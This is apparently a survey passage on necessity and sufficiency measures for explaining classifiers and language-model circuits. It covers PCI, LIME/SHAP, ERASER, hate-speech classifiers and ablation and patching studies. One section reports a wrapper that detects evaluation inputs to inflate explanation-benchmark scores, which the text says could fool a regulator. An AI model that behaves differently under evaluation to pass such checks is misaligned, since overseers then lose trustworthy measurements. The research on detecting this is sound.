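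Pearl's PNS compares two results for the same case, which a product of rates cannot do. In the betting game, the inputs are the guess and the coin. Let A be "the guess is heads" and B be "the player wins". The player wins on half of the inputs in A and loses on half of those outside it, so the product is 1/4, both in the honest game and with the crooked bookmaker. The true PNS is 1/2 in the honest game and 0 with the crooked bookmaker.

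The formula that SNRE optimises during training is closer to Pearl's. It takes the selected features from one example and the rest from another, calculates both rates with the same background features, and averages their product over many backgrounds. If the mask selects only the guess, the result is 1/2 for the honest game and 0 for the crooked one, so the training objective captures a difference between the games that the definition misses.

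The experiments measured PNS on new data for SNRE and 17 other methods, including four that also appear in this account.

| Method | Mushroom | GMSC (late payments) | Phishing websites | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNRE | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| Best rule-based method | 0.966 | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.720 |
| FANS | 0.380 | 0.538 | 0.679 | 0.546 |
| LEWIS | 0.503 | 0.347 | 0.675 | 0.458 |
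| LENS | 0.250 | 0.454 | 0.467 | 0.507 |
| NSEG | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.597 | 0.467 |

The lower four rows are weak evidence about those methods, because the methods produce features or scores rather than regions. The researchers drew a box around typical values of the features each method selected and scored the box instead. The rule-based methods already define regions, so they are a fairer comparison, and SNRE's lead over the best of them is much smaller. SNRE was also the only method trained to maximise the quantity being measured.

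### Causes that had no chance to act

In Pearl's PNS, everything between the cause and the outcome is free to change. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, argue that this can attribute an outcome to a cause that played no part in it. Their example is the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of 90 per cent of men but only 20 per cent of women, and refuses anyone it doesn't check. A man who fails the check still gets the loan 5 per cent of the time, and a woman who passes it is refused 10 per cent of the time.

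Alice has bad credit, and the bank refused her without checking it. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit with probability 0.9 and approved her despite the result with probability 0.05, so the PNS of her gender is 0.045. If her credit had been good, the bank would have checked it with probability 0.2 and approved her with probability 0.9, so the PNS of her credit is 0.18. By this measure, her credit is four times as important as her gender, although the bank never looked at her credit.

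Their alternative, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), takes from Halpern's definition of actual causation the idea of holding some facts fixed. Instead of searching for one choice of facts that reveals a dependence, PCI averages over many choices, so a computer can estimate it by sampling. To score one feature, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw the random noise in a causal model of the situation.
2. Draw a set of suspects that includes the feature, and a set of other facts, called witnesses, to hold fixed.
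3. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values, then again with alternative values. Use the same noise and witnesses both times.
4. Count a success if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second does not.

The score is the share of successes multiplied by the chance that a random set of suspects includes the feature. With one binary suspect and no witnesses, the score equals PNS.

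For Alice, the suspects are gender and credit, and the possible witness is whether she failed a credit check. If we hold fixed the fact that she didn't fail one, changing her gender gets her the loan whenever the bank would have checked a man. The published scores are 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit, which is the intuitive order. Without the witness, the order reverses, with 0.210 for gender and 0.240 for credit.

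The published figures don't quite follow the procedure, because they twice include the 2/3 chance of drawing a set that contains the feature. Following the procedure gives scores with the witness of 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit, so the order is the same. Oddly, though, about 0.233 of the credit score still comes from cases in which the bank would have checked a man but not a woman, where good credit helps Alice only if her gender changes too. If the procedure changed one suspect at a time, the scores would be 0.189 for gender and 0.045 for credit. Urbaniak and colleagues advise users to check whether their rankings hold for different sizes of suspect set, and this example is a good reason to do so.

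PCI also leaves out the first step of Pearl's procedure, which is to infer the noise from the evidence. Its average for Alice therefore includes cases in which the bank did check her credit, even though we know it didn't. PCI also measures sufficiency by whether the outcome recurs when the suspects keep their actual values, while Pearl's PS measures the effect of adding a cause to cases that lack it. Restoring Alice's actual values always led to a refusal, so the sufficiency part was the same for gender and credit, and only the necessity part distinguished them.

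PCI's advantage is speed. On a family of test problems with known actual causes, an exact search reached its 60-minute limit at about 17 variables. A version of PCI that measures only necessity could handle between 73 and 145 variables, depending on its settings. It identified the right causes more than 85 per cent of the time on problems with up to about 60 variables. Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only with a rare combination of witnesses, and in the worst case, finding it takes as long as the exact search.

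PCI also works with continuous outcomes. In a simulated epidemic where removing either lockdown or masks alone could not separate their effects, PCI assigned lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks, and lockdown scored higher in 18 of 20 simulated histories. PCI requires a complete causal model that can generate counterfactuals, which someone would have to build and justify for an epidemic.

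### What one joint score hides

As the AND and OR classifiers showed, PNS cannot distinguish a feature that is always necessary from one that is always sufficient, which matters when people want advice. Suppose two banks consider whether applicants have savings and a guarantor, and that the two are independent. The first bank requires both, and 10 per cent of its applicants have a guarantor. The second requires at least one, and 90 per cent of its applicants have a guarantor.

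| Bank | PN of savings | PS of savings | PNS of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires both | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Requires either | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Customers of the two banks need opposite advice. An approved applicant at the first bank would certainly have been refused without savings, but a refused applicant without savings would probably gain nothing by acquiring them. At the second bank, savings would get every refused applicant approved, but few approved applicants needed them. Ranking features by PNS would also put savings at either bank below a feature with middling PN and PS, even though savings perfectly explain the approvals at the first bank and the refusals at the second.

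This happened in the SNRE experiments. On the late-payments dataset, all 18 methods had a necessity score of at least 0.978, so nearly all the differences in PNS came from sufficiency. SNRE had one of the lowest necessity scores, 0.982, but by far the highest PNS, because its sufficiency was 1. Someone who saw only the joint scores might conclude that the other methods had failed to find necessary conditions.

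Which component to report depends on who is asking. LEWIS uses its sufficiency score for people who were refused, because they want to know what would get them approved, and its necessity score for people who were approved. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) shows that PS can be small even when a cause almost completely explains a single event that has already happened, and argues that PS measures something else. That is reasonable for an investigator working backwards from one accident, but an engineer who wants to know how often the same fault would cause an accident elsewhere needs PS, which no joint score supplies.

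## Using necessity and sufficiency to judge explanations

Programs such as SHAP rank a classifier's features by importance, but "important" is ambiguous. It can mean that changing the feature would change the output (necessity), or that keeping the feature would preserve the output (sufficiency). Anyone who can run the classifier can test both, and so grade explanations produced by other methods. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) set out a general scheme for this in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, with two scores taken from Halpern's account of partial explanations.

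### The α and β scores

Suppose a feature x_j has the value a and the classifier's output is y*. The two scores are:

- α, for necessity: P(x_j = a is a cause of y* | x_j = a, y = y*)
- β, for sufficiency: P(y = y* | do(x_j = a))

Both are averages over a chosen set of cases. "Cause" in α can mean an actual cause in Halpern's sense, but Mothilal and colleagues calculate α using the simpler test of whether changing x_j alone would change the output. Under this test, α equals PN for a yes-or-no feature.

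Their example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5. At the input (1, 1, 1) the total is 0.6. Removing x₁ lowers it to 0.2 and changes the output, so x₁ is necessary. Removing x₂ or x₃ leaves 0.5, which is still enough. No feature is sufficient alone, since even x₁ contributes only 0.4, but x₁ and x₂ together reach 0.5 whatever x₃ is. If all eight inputs are equally common, the scores are:

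| Features set to 1 | α (changing them all to 0) | β |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 0.5 |

By symmetry, x₃ scores the same as x₂, and the pair x₁ and x₃ the same as x₁ and x₂.

β differs from PS because it includes cases where the feature or the output was already present. For x₂, β is 0.5, but PS is 1/3. Three inputs lack x₂ and have an output of 0, and adding x₂ changes the output for only one of them, (1, 0, 0).

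Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods address α, while SHAP and LIME address β. This is only half right for LIME, which runs the classifier on randomly altered copies of an input, fits a linear formula to the results and uses the coefficients as importance scores. As Mothilal and colleagues note, each coefficient estimates the difference between β with the feature and β without it. If LIME drew all eight inputs equally often, the coefficient of x₂ would be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. This is the risk difference, which equals PNS when a feature never prevents the output, so it reflects necessity as much as sufficiency.

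### Estimating the scores by searching for counterfactuals

Computing α exactly takes too long for a model with many features. Mothilal and colleagues therefore use programs that search for counterfactual examples (nearby inputs with a different output). To estimate necessity, they let the search change only x_j. To estimate sufficiency, they hold x_j fixed and let the search change everything else:

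necessity = share of requested counterfactuals found when only x_j can change

sufficiency = (share found when every feature can change) − (share found when x_j is fixed)

Suppose we request four counterfactuals for each of 200 applicants, 800 in all. If the search finds 240 of them by changing income alone, the necessity of income is 240/800 = 0.3. If it finds all 800 when every feature is free to change and 760 when income is held fixed, the sufficiency of income is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

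These estimates can be far from α and β, because they depend on whether a search finds any change that works, while α and β measure how often changes work. In the example above, β is 0.75 for x₁, but the estimated sufficiency is 0 because a search with x₁ fixed at 1 can still find the counterfactual (1, 0, 0). Only a set that guarantees the output, such as x₁ and x₂, would score 1. Estimated necessity can instead be too high. In the earlier example of a bank with a £30,000 income threshold, an approved applicant's income would get a necessity of 1 if the researchers requested one counterfactual, however rare incomes below the threshold are.

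A feature's measured necessity also depends on how many counterfactuals the researchers request, because only distinct ones count. A yes-or-no feature has one alternative value, so it allows only one counterfactual, and its necessity cannot exceed 1/8 when the researchers request eight.

### How LIME and SHAP scored

Mothilal and colleagues tested 200 inputs from each of three datasets: Adult (8 features), LendingClub (loan repayment, 8 features), and German credit (20 features). They searched for counterfactuals with DiCE and with an earlier method by Wachter and colleagues, which they reran from random starting points.

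On German credit, none of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest had a necessity above 50 per cent, and the figure was often below 30 per cent. Changing the 17 features outside the top three almost always changed the model's prediction. This gap is not strong evidence against the rankings, because it compares one feature with 17. Lower-ranked features mostly had lower necessity, as they should if the rankings are informative. The exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult, which was usually education.

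The grade that the lender gives each loan is the dominant feature in LendingClub. LIME ranked it first for 98 per cent of inputs and SHAP for 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but its necessity fell quickly as the researchers requested more. Part of that fall was unavoidable because the grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six counterfactuals.

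Sufficiency was close to 0 for every top-ranked feature on Adult and German credit, and below 20 per cent for the loan grade when DiCE was used to find counterfactuals. Given how sufficiency was estimated, this shows only that no single feature guaranteed the output, which is true of most models with many features. It still means that a decision can change even when a highly ranked feature stays the same. The Wachter method gave higher sufficiency on LendingClub, but only because it often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals, and the formula counts a failed search as evidence of sufficiency.

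The researchers also scored each feature's importance by counting how often it changed in the counterfactuals. On the German credit dataset, the correlation between the scores from DiCE and those from LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. DiCE's top two features were the number of loans an applicant already had and the number of people they supported, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

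The disagreements were larger for a neural network that predicts hospital admission from 222 features. LIME and SHAP scores had agreed closely on Adult and LendingClub but were almost uncorrelated for this model. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26 per cent of cases, this feature was the severity level that a nurse assigns on arrival. LIME gave the most weight to patients' complaints, DiCE to the nurse's assessment and SHAP to demographic details. An auditor who used only LIME might therefore conclude that the model made little use of demographic details, even though changing them could alter its predictions.

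### The choice of reference values

SHAP's scores can change considerably with the background data it uses as a reference distribution. The longer version of *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* gives an example with two features distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The classifier outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, and the input is (1, 1).

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
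|---|---|---|
| SHAP, median values as background | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, all training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| DiCE, share of counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |

When x₁ is 1, replacing x₂ with its median of 0.5 gives a total of exactly 0.5. The output doesn't change, so x₂ seems irrelevant, but any lower value of x₂ would change the output. The main experiments used medians as the background because SHAP is slow with more data, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put SHAP at a disadvantage.

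DiCE's nearly equal scores are misleading in a different way. If we redraw one feature uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the other at 1, the output changes 89 per cent of the time when we redraw x₁ and 50 per cent when we redraw x₂, so x₁ is clearly more necessary. DiCE's scores don't reflect this difference because DiCE tends to change both features and scores each by how often it changes, not by how often changing it alone changes the output.

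One reply to the objection about reference values is to choose values that suit the question. If an applicant wants a bank's refusal overturned, for example, the values should come from applications that the bank would approve. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses counterfactual examples as SHAP's background data, and reports that the resulting scores better indicate which changes would overturn an adverse decision. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that these Shapley scores equal the frequency scores if the counterfactuals meet certain conditions. The two families of methods therefore disagree partly because they compare the input with different alternatives.

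### Removing words from a text

Researchers who work on language had similar tests before the α and β scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. They proposed two measures of whether a rationale, the words that an explanation selects, really influenced the model:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the rationale

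sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the rationale alone

Confidence here is the probability that the model assigns to its original prediction. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that a film review is positive, 35 per cent confident without the rationale and 85 per cent confident with only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost by removing the rationale, here 0.55, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the confidence lost by keeping only the rationale, here 0.05, and lower is better.

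On film reviews, rationales from LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for words chosen at random. Rationales from the model's attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes to its calculations, agreed more closely than LIME's with the passages people had marked, but scored worse on comprehensiveness. The marked passages are evidence for the label, but a model may have used something else.

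ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure changes in a model's confidence, whereas PN and PS are probabilities that its prediction changes. In a task with two labels, suppose removing a rationale lowers confidence from 0.99 to 0.51. Comprehensiveness is 0.48, but the prediction hasn't changed. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.10 but changes the prediction, so only this second case would add to PN. PS concerns texts that lack both the rationale and the prediction, while ERASER's sufficiency always starts from a text that has both. ERASER also makes one fixed deletion from each text, while PN and PS average over many cases.

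### Inputs unlike the training data

A common objection to removal tests is that when half the words are missing from a review, the model's confidence might fall because the text is unlike anything it saw in training, and not because information was lost. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this objection is too weak, because for one trained model there is no doubt that replacing the words caused the fall in confidence.

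Their own objection is that these explanations mislead people, who expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on unfamiliar inputs, the output depends heavily on the random numbers that training started from and on settings the designer chose. Suppose a model classifies the sentiment of single words, and the test replaces each word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every score then depends on the model's confidence on the placeholder, which it learned nothing about from the data.

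Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of each training text to the training data, with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. This made the models much more robust to missing words and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. It is a good solution for someone still building a model, but it doesn't help explain a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different words.

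Hase and colleagues used models trained in this way to compare several methods for finding rationales, giving each the same amount of compute. Only one, a local search they developed, consistently did better than random search. It beat the next best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. So a method such as LIME can score badly because it searches poorly for high-scoring rationales, even if its explanation of the model is reasonable.

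### Raising the scores without improving the explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can inflate both ERASER measures without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input is a full text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed. A wrapper around the model then does one of three things:

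- For a full text, it returns the model's usual output.
- For a rationale alone, it reports complete confidence in the original prediction.
- For a text without its rationale, it reports no confidence in that prediction.

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of ERASER's sufficiency so that higher is better. The sum of the two measures is then the confidence on the rationale alone minus the confidence without it, so it can't exceed 1. These are the results for film reviews:

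| Source of rationales | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Sum of both measures | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random words scored twice as high with the wrapper as LIME did without it. The inflated scores are technically correct, because removing those words does change the wrapped model's output, but they don't imply that the model relies on those words when it processes a normal review. This trick could fool a regulator who accepts scores from a developer, but not a researcher who compares several explanation methods on one fixed model.

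Training a separate model to evaluate explanations doesn't solve the problem. EVAL-X, which is trained on randomly masked texts and their true labels, checks whether an explanation contains enough evidence to recover the label. Hsia and colleagues gave it the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. EVAL-X was right 83.7 per cent of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5 per cent to pass the test, even though these explanations used nothing from the classifier except its prediction. EVAL-X measures whether words are evidence for a label, but the classifier may not have used that evidence.

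### What the scores reveal about hate-speech classifiers

Replacing words with other plausible words avoids the unnatural gaps and should make edited texts harder for a wrapper to detect. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to score individual words. In "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as fairly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, since merely mentioning women is harmless.

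One method for a hate speech classifier estimates a word's necessity by blanking out random groups of words that include it, filling the gaps with a language model and counting how often the prediction changes. It estimates sufficiency by keeping the word, replacing others and counting how often the text is still classed as hateful. The language model is trained only on harmless texts, because otherwise it might add hateful text around a word like "women", and the resulting classification would be wrongly attributed to the identity term.

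Balkır and colleagues' definitions match PN and PS, but their estimates leave out the conditions on the original output, which can make an irrelevant word seem necessary. In a two-word text where only the first word affects the classifier, changing the second word alone never alters the prediction, but changing both words always does. The estimates give a change to k words a weight of 1/k. If both changes are equally common, the second word's estimated necessity is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, although its PN is 0.

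They applied the method to six classifiers, trained on three datasets labeled for either hate speech or abuse in general. They scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences, then checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or supportive sentences about the same groups. The table shows three of the six classifiers.

| Classifier (dataset, label) | Group | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
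|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |
| Vidgen, hate | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |

The Founta classifier had similar necessity scores for both words but very different sufficiency scores, and it flagged most harmless sentences about Muslims. Across all 12 combinations of classifier and group, the error rates follow the same order as the sufficiency scores, with one exception. This match is partly expected, because keeping "Muslims" and filling the rest with harmless text is close to testing harmless sentences about Muslims directly. It still shows that the estimate works despite its shortcuts.

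Low necessity went with a different error, flagging angry remarks about objects such as vegetables. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for "women", 0.54, and flagged 37 per cent of these remarks. It also flagged 72 per cent of abuse aimed at individuals, which would be a mistake only for a hate speech classifier. The Vidgen hate speech classifier had the highest necessity scores and flagged no remarks of either kind.

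A single importance score did not show these differences. SHAP gave "Muslims" similar scores in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, although the first flagged 78 per cent of harmless mentions and the second 22 per cent. The word's sufficiency scores differed more, at 0.82 and 0.41. LIME gave the word a score of about 0 in the Davidson hate speech classifier, although that classifier also flagged 78 per cent of harmless mentions.

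### Ranking the evidence for oil and gas

A recent application is to prospect risking, in which geologists estimate whether a site contains oil or gas before drilling. In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers to predict the outcome from records of drilled sites with 35 attributes, many of them experts' gradings of seismic patterns. On 101 test sites, the classifiers' accuracies were 71 to 75 per cent.

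They avoided searching for counterfactuals, which is slow and unreliable when there are many features. For necessity, they varied one attribute of a site over a range of values and counted how often the prediction changed. For sufficiency, they copied the attribute's value from one site into sites with the opposite prediction and counted how many of those predictions switched. This sufficiency measure is closer to PS than β is, because it starts from cases where the output is absent.

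Chowdhury and colleagues expected a sound explanation to rank features in order of both necessity and sufficiency. SHAP's rankings followed the order of sufficiency for all four classifiers. LIME and SHAP both failed to follow the order of necessity for two classifiers, where the second-ranked feature was more necessary on average than the first. These two failures are not independent, because one classifier is a weighted vote in which the other has five of seven votes. The researchers also averaged each feature's score over all sites before comparing it with the rankings, so a ranking that was right for one unusual site could count as a failure.

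This expectation is too strict. In the earlier loan example, when only 10 per cent of applicants had guarantors, a job had a higher PN than a guarantor but a lower β (0.55 compared with 1). No single ranking can order the two features correctly on both measures, so failing on one measure does not show that an explanation is wrong.

### Known answers and human users

Necessity and sufficiency scores describe how a model responds to changes. The test of FANS on a synthetic graph showed that high scores don't guarantee that a method has found the features a researcher knows to be correct. Finding out whether the scores help people make better decisions requires experiments with users.

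*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researchers have used to predict undiscovered relationships between biological entities, such as genes, from a network of published facts. To explain a prediction, the system looks for chains of known facts that connect the two entities. A chain's sufficiency is the prediction's score when the network contains only that chain, and its necessity is the fall in score when the chain is missing. Retraining the predictor for every chain would take too long, so the system estimates both values with a second model trained to imitate the predictor, and the estimates depend on how well it does so.

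Biomedical researchers at seven organisations tried the system, and their feedback was very positive, particularly about the explanations. The feedback was qualitative and didn't compare explanations chosen by these scores with explanations chosen another way. Laboratory tests confirmed two of three predictions that biologists had selected. That is evidence for the predictor, but a correct prediction can still come with a chain of facts unrelated to why the relationship holds.

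## Necessary and sufficient parts of a model's computation

The tests so far change a model's input. Researchers can also change its internal computation to find out which parts of the network produce an output. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a set of neurons that transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total that later layers take as input. A circuit is a small set of these parts, or of the connections between them, that is responsible for some behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

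### Removing, keeping and copying a part

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary. The researcher runs the model on a text, replaces the part's activations with zero or with their average over many texts, and measures how much the output changes.

Researchers commonly test sufficiency in two ways. One is to keep the chosen part and ablate everything else. The other is activation patching, in which they run the model on two texts, copy the part's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

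Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give scores for the two tests that use ablation. If M is the model's average performance on a behaviour,

necessity = 1 − M(without the part) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(with only the part) / M(full model)

Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of addition problems. It solves 30 per cent after researchers ablate ten of its neurons, and 72 per cent if they instead ablate all the others. The ten neurons then have a necessity of 1 − 30/90 = 0.67 and a sufficiency of 72/90 = 0.8. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both tests on random sets of the same size, since removing any ten neurons may lower accuracy somewhat.

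Ablation resembles PN, because it starts from a run in which the part is active and the output has occurred. Patching resembles PS, because it starts from a run that lacks both. The two methods can give different results, as PN and PS do for the OR and AND classifiers. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a word, patching in one produces the word, but ablating one while both are active does not prevent it.

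### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured necessity by ablation and sufficiency by patching in Pythia-1b, a small open language model. They used pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "is" and "are". Their measure, the agreement gap G, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the first sentence's verb and the second's. The scores are

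necessity = (G on the first sentence − G after ablation) / G on the first sentence

sufficiency = (G on the first sentence − G after patching) / (G on the first sentence − G on the second)

The denominator of the sufficiency formula is the effect of changing the noun, so a sufficiency of 1 means that copying the part's activations from the second sentence has as much effect as changing "key" to "keys".

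For a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, the results on 192 pairs were:

| Run on the first sentence | G | Typical odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.48 | 32 to 1 for the right verb | |
| Circuit set to its average | 0.76 | 2 to 1 for the right verb | necessity (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78% |
| Circuit patched from the second sentence | −2.29 | 10 to 1 for the wrong verb | sufficiency (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83% |

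Ten of the neurons act at the subject noun and respond most strongly to plurals. The attention head carries this information to the end of the phrase, where the other eight neurons adjust the probabilities of the verbs. Yao and colleagues also intervened on the same head together with every neuron in the relevant layers at those positions. This involved about 6,000 times as many neurons, but the scores rose only to 83 and 88 per cent.

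These percentages, like ERASER's measures, are not PN or PS. If ablation lowered the gap to 0.76 in every sentence, the right verb would still be more probable than the wrong one, so the circuit's PN for the choice of verb would be 0. If patching moved the gap to −2.29 in every sentence, PS would be 1.

Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand and do not consider it complete, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. The circuit still worked on sentences they had not used to find it. On 80 pairs based on natural text from Wikipedia, it was 73 per cent necessary and 82 per cent sufficient.

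The necessary parts also changed during training. The model learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of its training steps, when two heads in layer 15 carried the information. By step 18,000 of 143,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Accuracy was 99 per cent at step 2,000 and 95 per cent at the end, so two versions of a model can have similar accuracy but depend on different parts.

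### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Yao and colleagues started with a behaviour and looked for the neurons behind it. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for groups of neurons first, then investigated what each group did. For each of ten million texts, they estimated which neurons in the model Llama-3.1-8B had the most influence on the predicted next token. They then grouped neurons that were influential on the same texts unusually often, and tested the groups on new texts.

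They measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A group passes on a given text, within a chosen set of layers, if it meets three conditions:

- Ablating the group changes the predictions by at least 0.7.
- Ablating the other neurons in those layers changes the predictions by at most 0.2.
- Ablating the group and the other neurons together changes the predictions by at least 0.7.

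Without the last condition, any group would count as sufficient in a layer that contributes nothing to the prediction. The last two tests leave unchanged a few "always on" neurons, which influence more than a fifth of all texts.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 texts ending in "an".

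| Neurons ablated in the six layers | Median change in predictions |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All except the six and four always-on neurons | 0.053 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |

After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, ablating the six neurons changed the most probable next word from "essential" to "crucial". The neurons affect the prediction of the word after "an", not the choice of "an" itself. They are sufficient only as a substitute for the 86,016 neurons in their six layers, since the model's attention heads and its other 26 layers were working normally throughout.

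Ablating the six neurons did more damage than ablating nearly everything in their layers. This may be because some of the remaining neurons promote words that begin with consonants, and the six normally outweigh them.

The method found thousands of groups, for tasks such as closing brackets, copying names and adding numbers. Groups of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new texts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. Only 3.3 per cent of texts had a group that passed across 12 or more layers. The search may have missed groups, but most of the model's predictions have no known explanation of this kind.

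### When other parts make up for the loss

Shilov and colleagues also removed the six "an" neurons one at a time on 100 texts where the group had passed. They had already ablated the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones.

| Members of the group kept | Average change in predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest neuron | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

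An experimenter who ablated only one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered, because the other five can compensate for the loss of even the strongest. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

Redundancy was even greater in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026). BERT is an older language model that converts a text into lists of numbers. For each of six AI text generators, Blicharz and Grunwald trained a probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, to tell the generator's text from human text using 9,216 of these numbers, which they call neurons. In each case, a selection procedure picked out fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons.

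A new probe that used only the most consistently selected neurons had an accuracy of 86.5 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 per cent for the original probe, which used all the neurons. Yet setting the selected neurons to their average values barely affected the original probe, because thousands of other neurons carried much the same information. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere.

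Blicharz and Grunwald call the selected neurons sufficient. The neurons are sufficient in the statistical sense, because they hold enough information for a new probe to work well, but they are much weaker as causes of the original probe's output. Copying their values from AI-written texts into human ones switched the original probe's answer to "AI" in only 1.1 to 8.2 per cent of cases. This is a low PS, although it was 10 to 16 times the rate for random sets of neurons.

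The probe only adds up numbers that BERT has already computed, so no part of BERT can respond to the edit. In a running language model, however, a later part that normally contributes little can contribute more when an earlier part stops contributing. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

A small example shows the difference between redundancy and self-repair. Suppose a model writes "is" whenever two of its parts, A and B, together contribute at least 2 points in favour of that word.

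| | A | B | B after ablating A | Total after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Self-repair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Ablating A leaves "is" in place in both cases, so A was not necessary. With self-repair, however, A alone produced "is" in the original run, and B was only a backup, like Billy's throw at the bottle. Halpern's definition of actual causation suggests holding B at its actual value of 0 while ablating A. The total then falls to 0 and "is" disappears, so A was an actual cause. With redundancy, B was already contributing 3, so holding it fixed leaves "is" in place, and one has to ablate A and B together.

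Yao and colleagues used a similar technique to trace which attention head each neuron acted through. They changed a neuron's activation, then repeated the change with the head's input from that position held at its original value. They credited the head with any effect that disappeared.

Ablation therefore correctly shows whether the output would have been different without A. It understates A's role only if we use it to measure how much A contributed when present.

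Conversely, a few parts can be necessary but far from sufficient. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models distinguish living agents from inanimate causes. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by one like "storm". They patched connections from runs on the first kind of sentence into runs on the second. To recover 85 per cent of the difference, they had to patch 1.7 per cent of connections in one model and 7 to 13 per cent in the others. But ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections destroyed over 90 per cent of the effect in every model.

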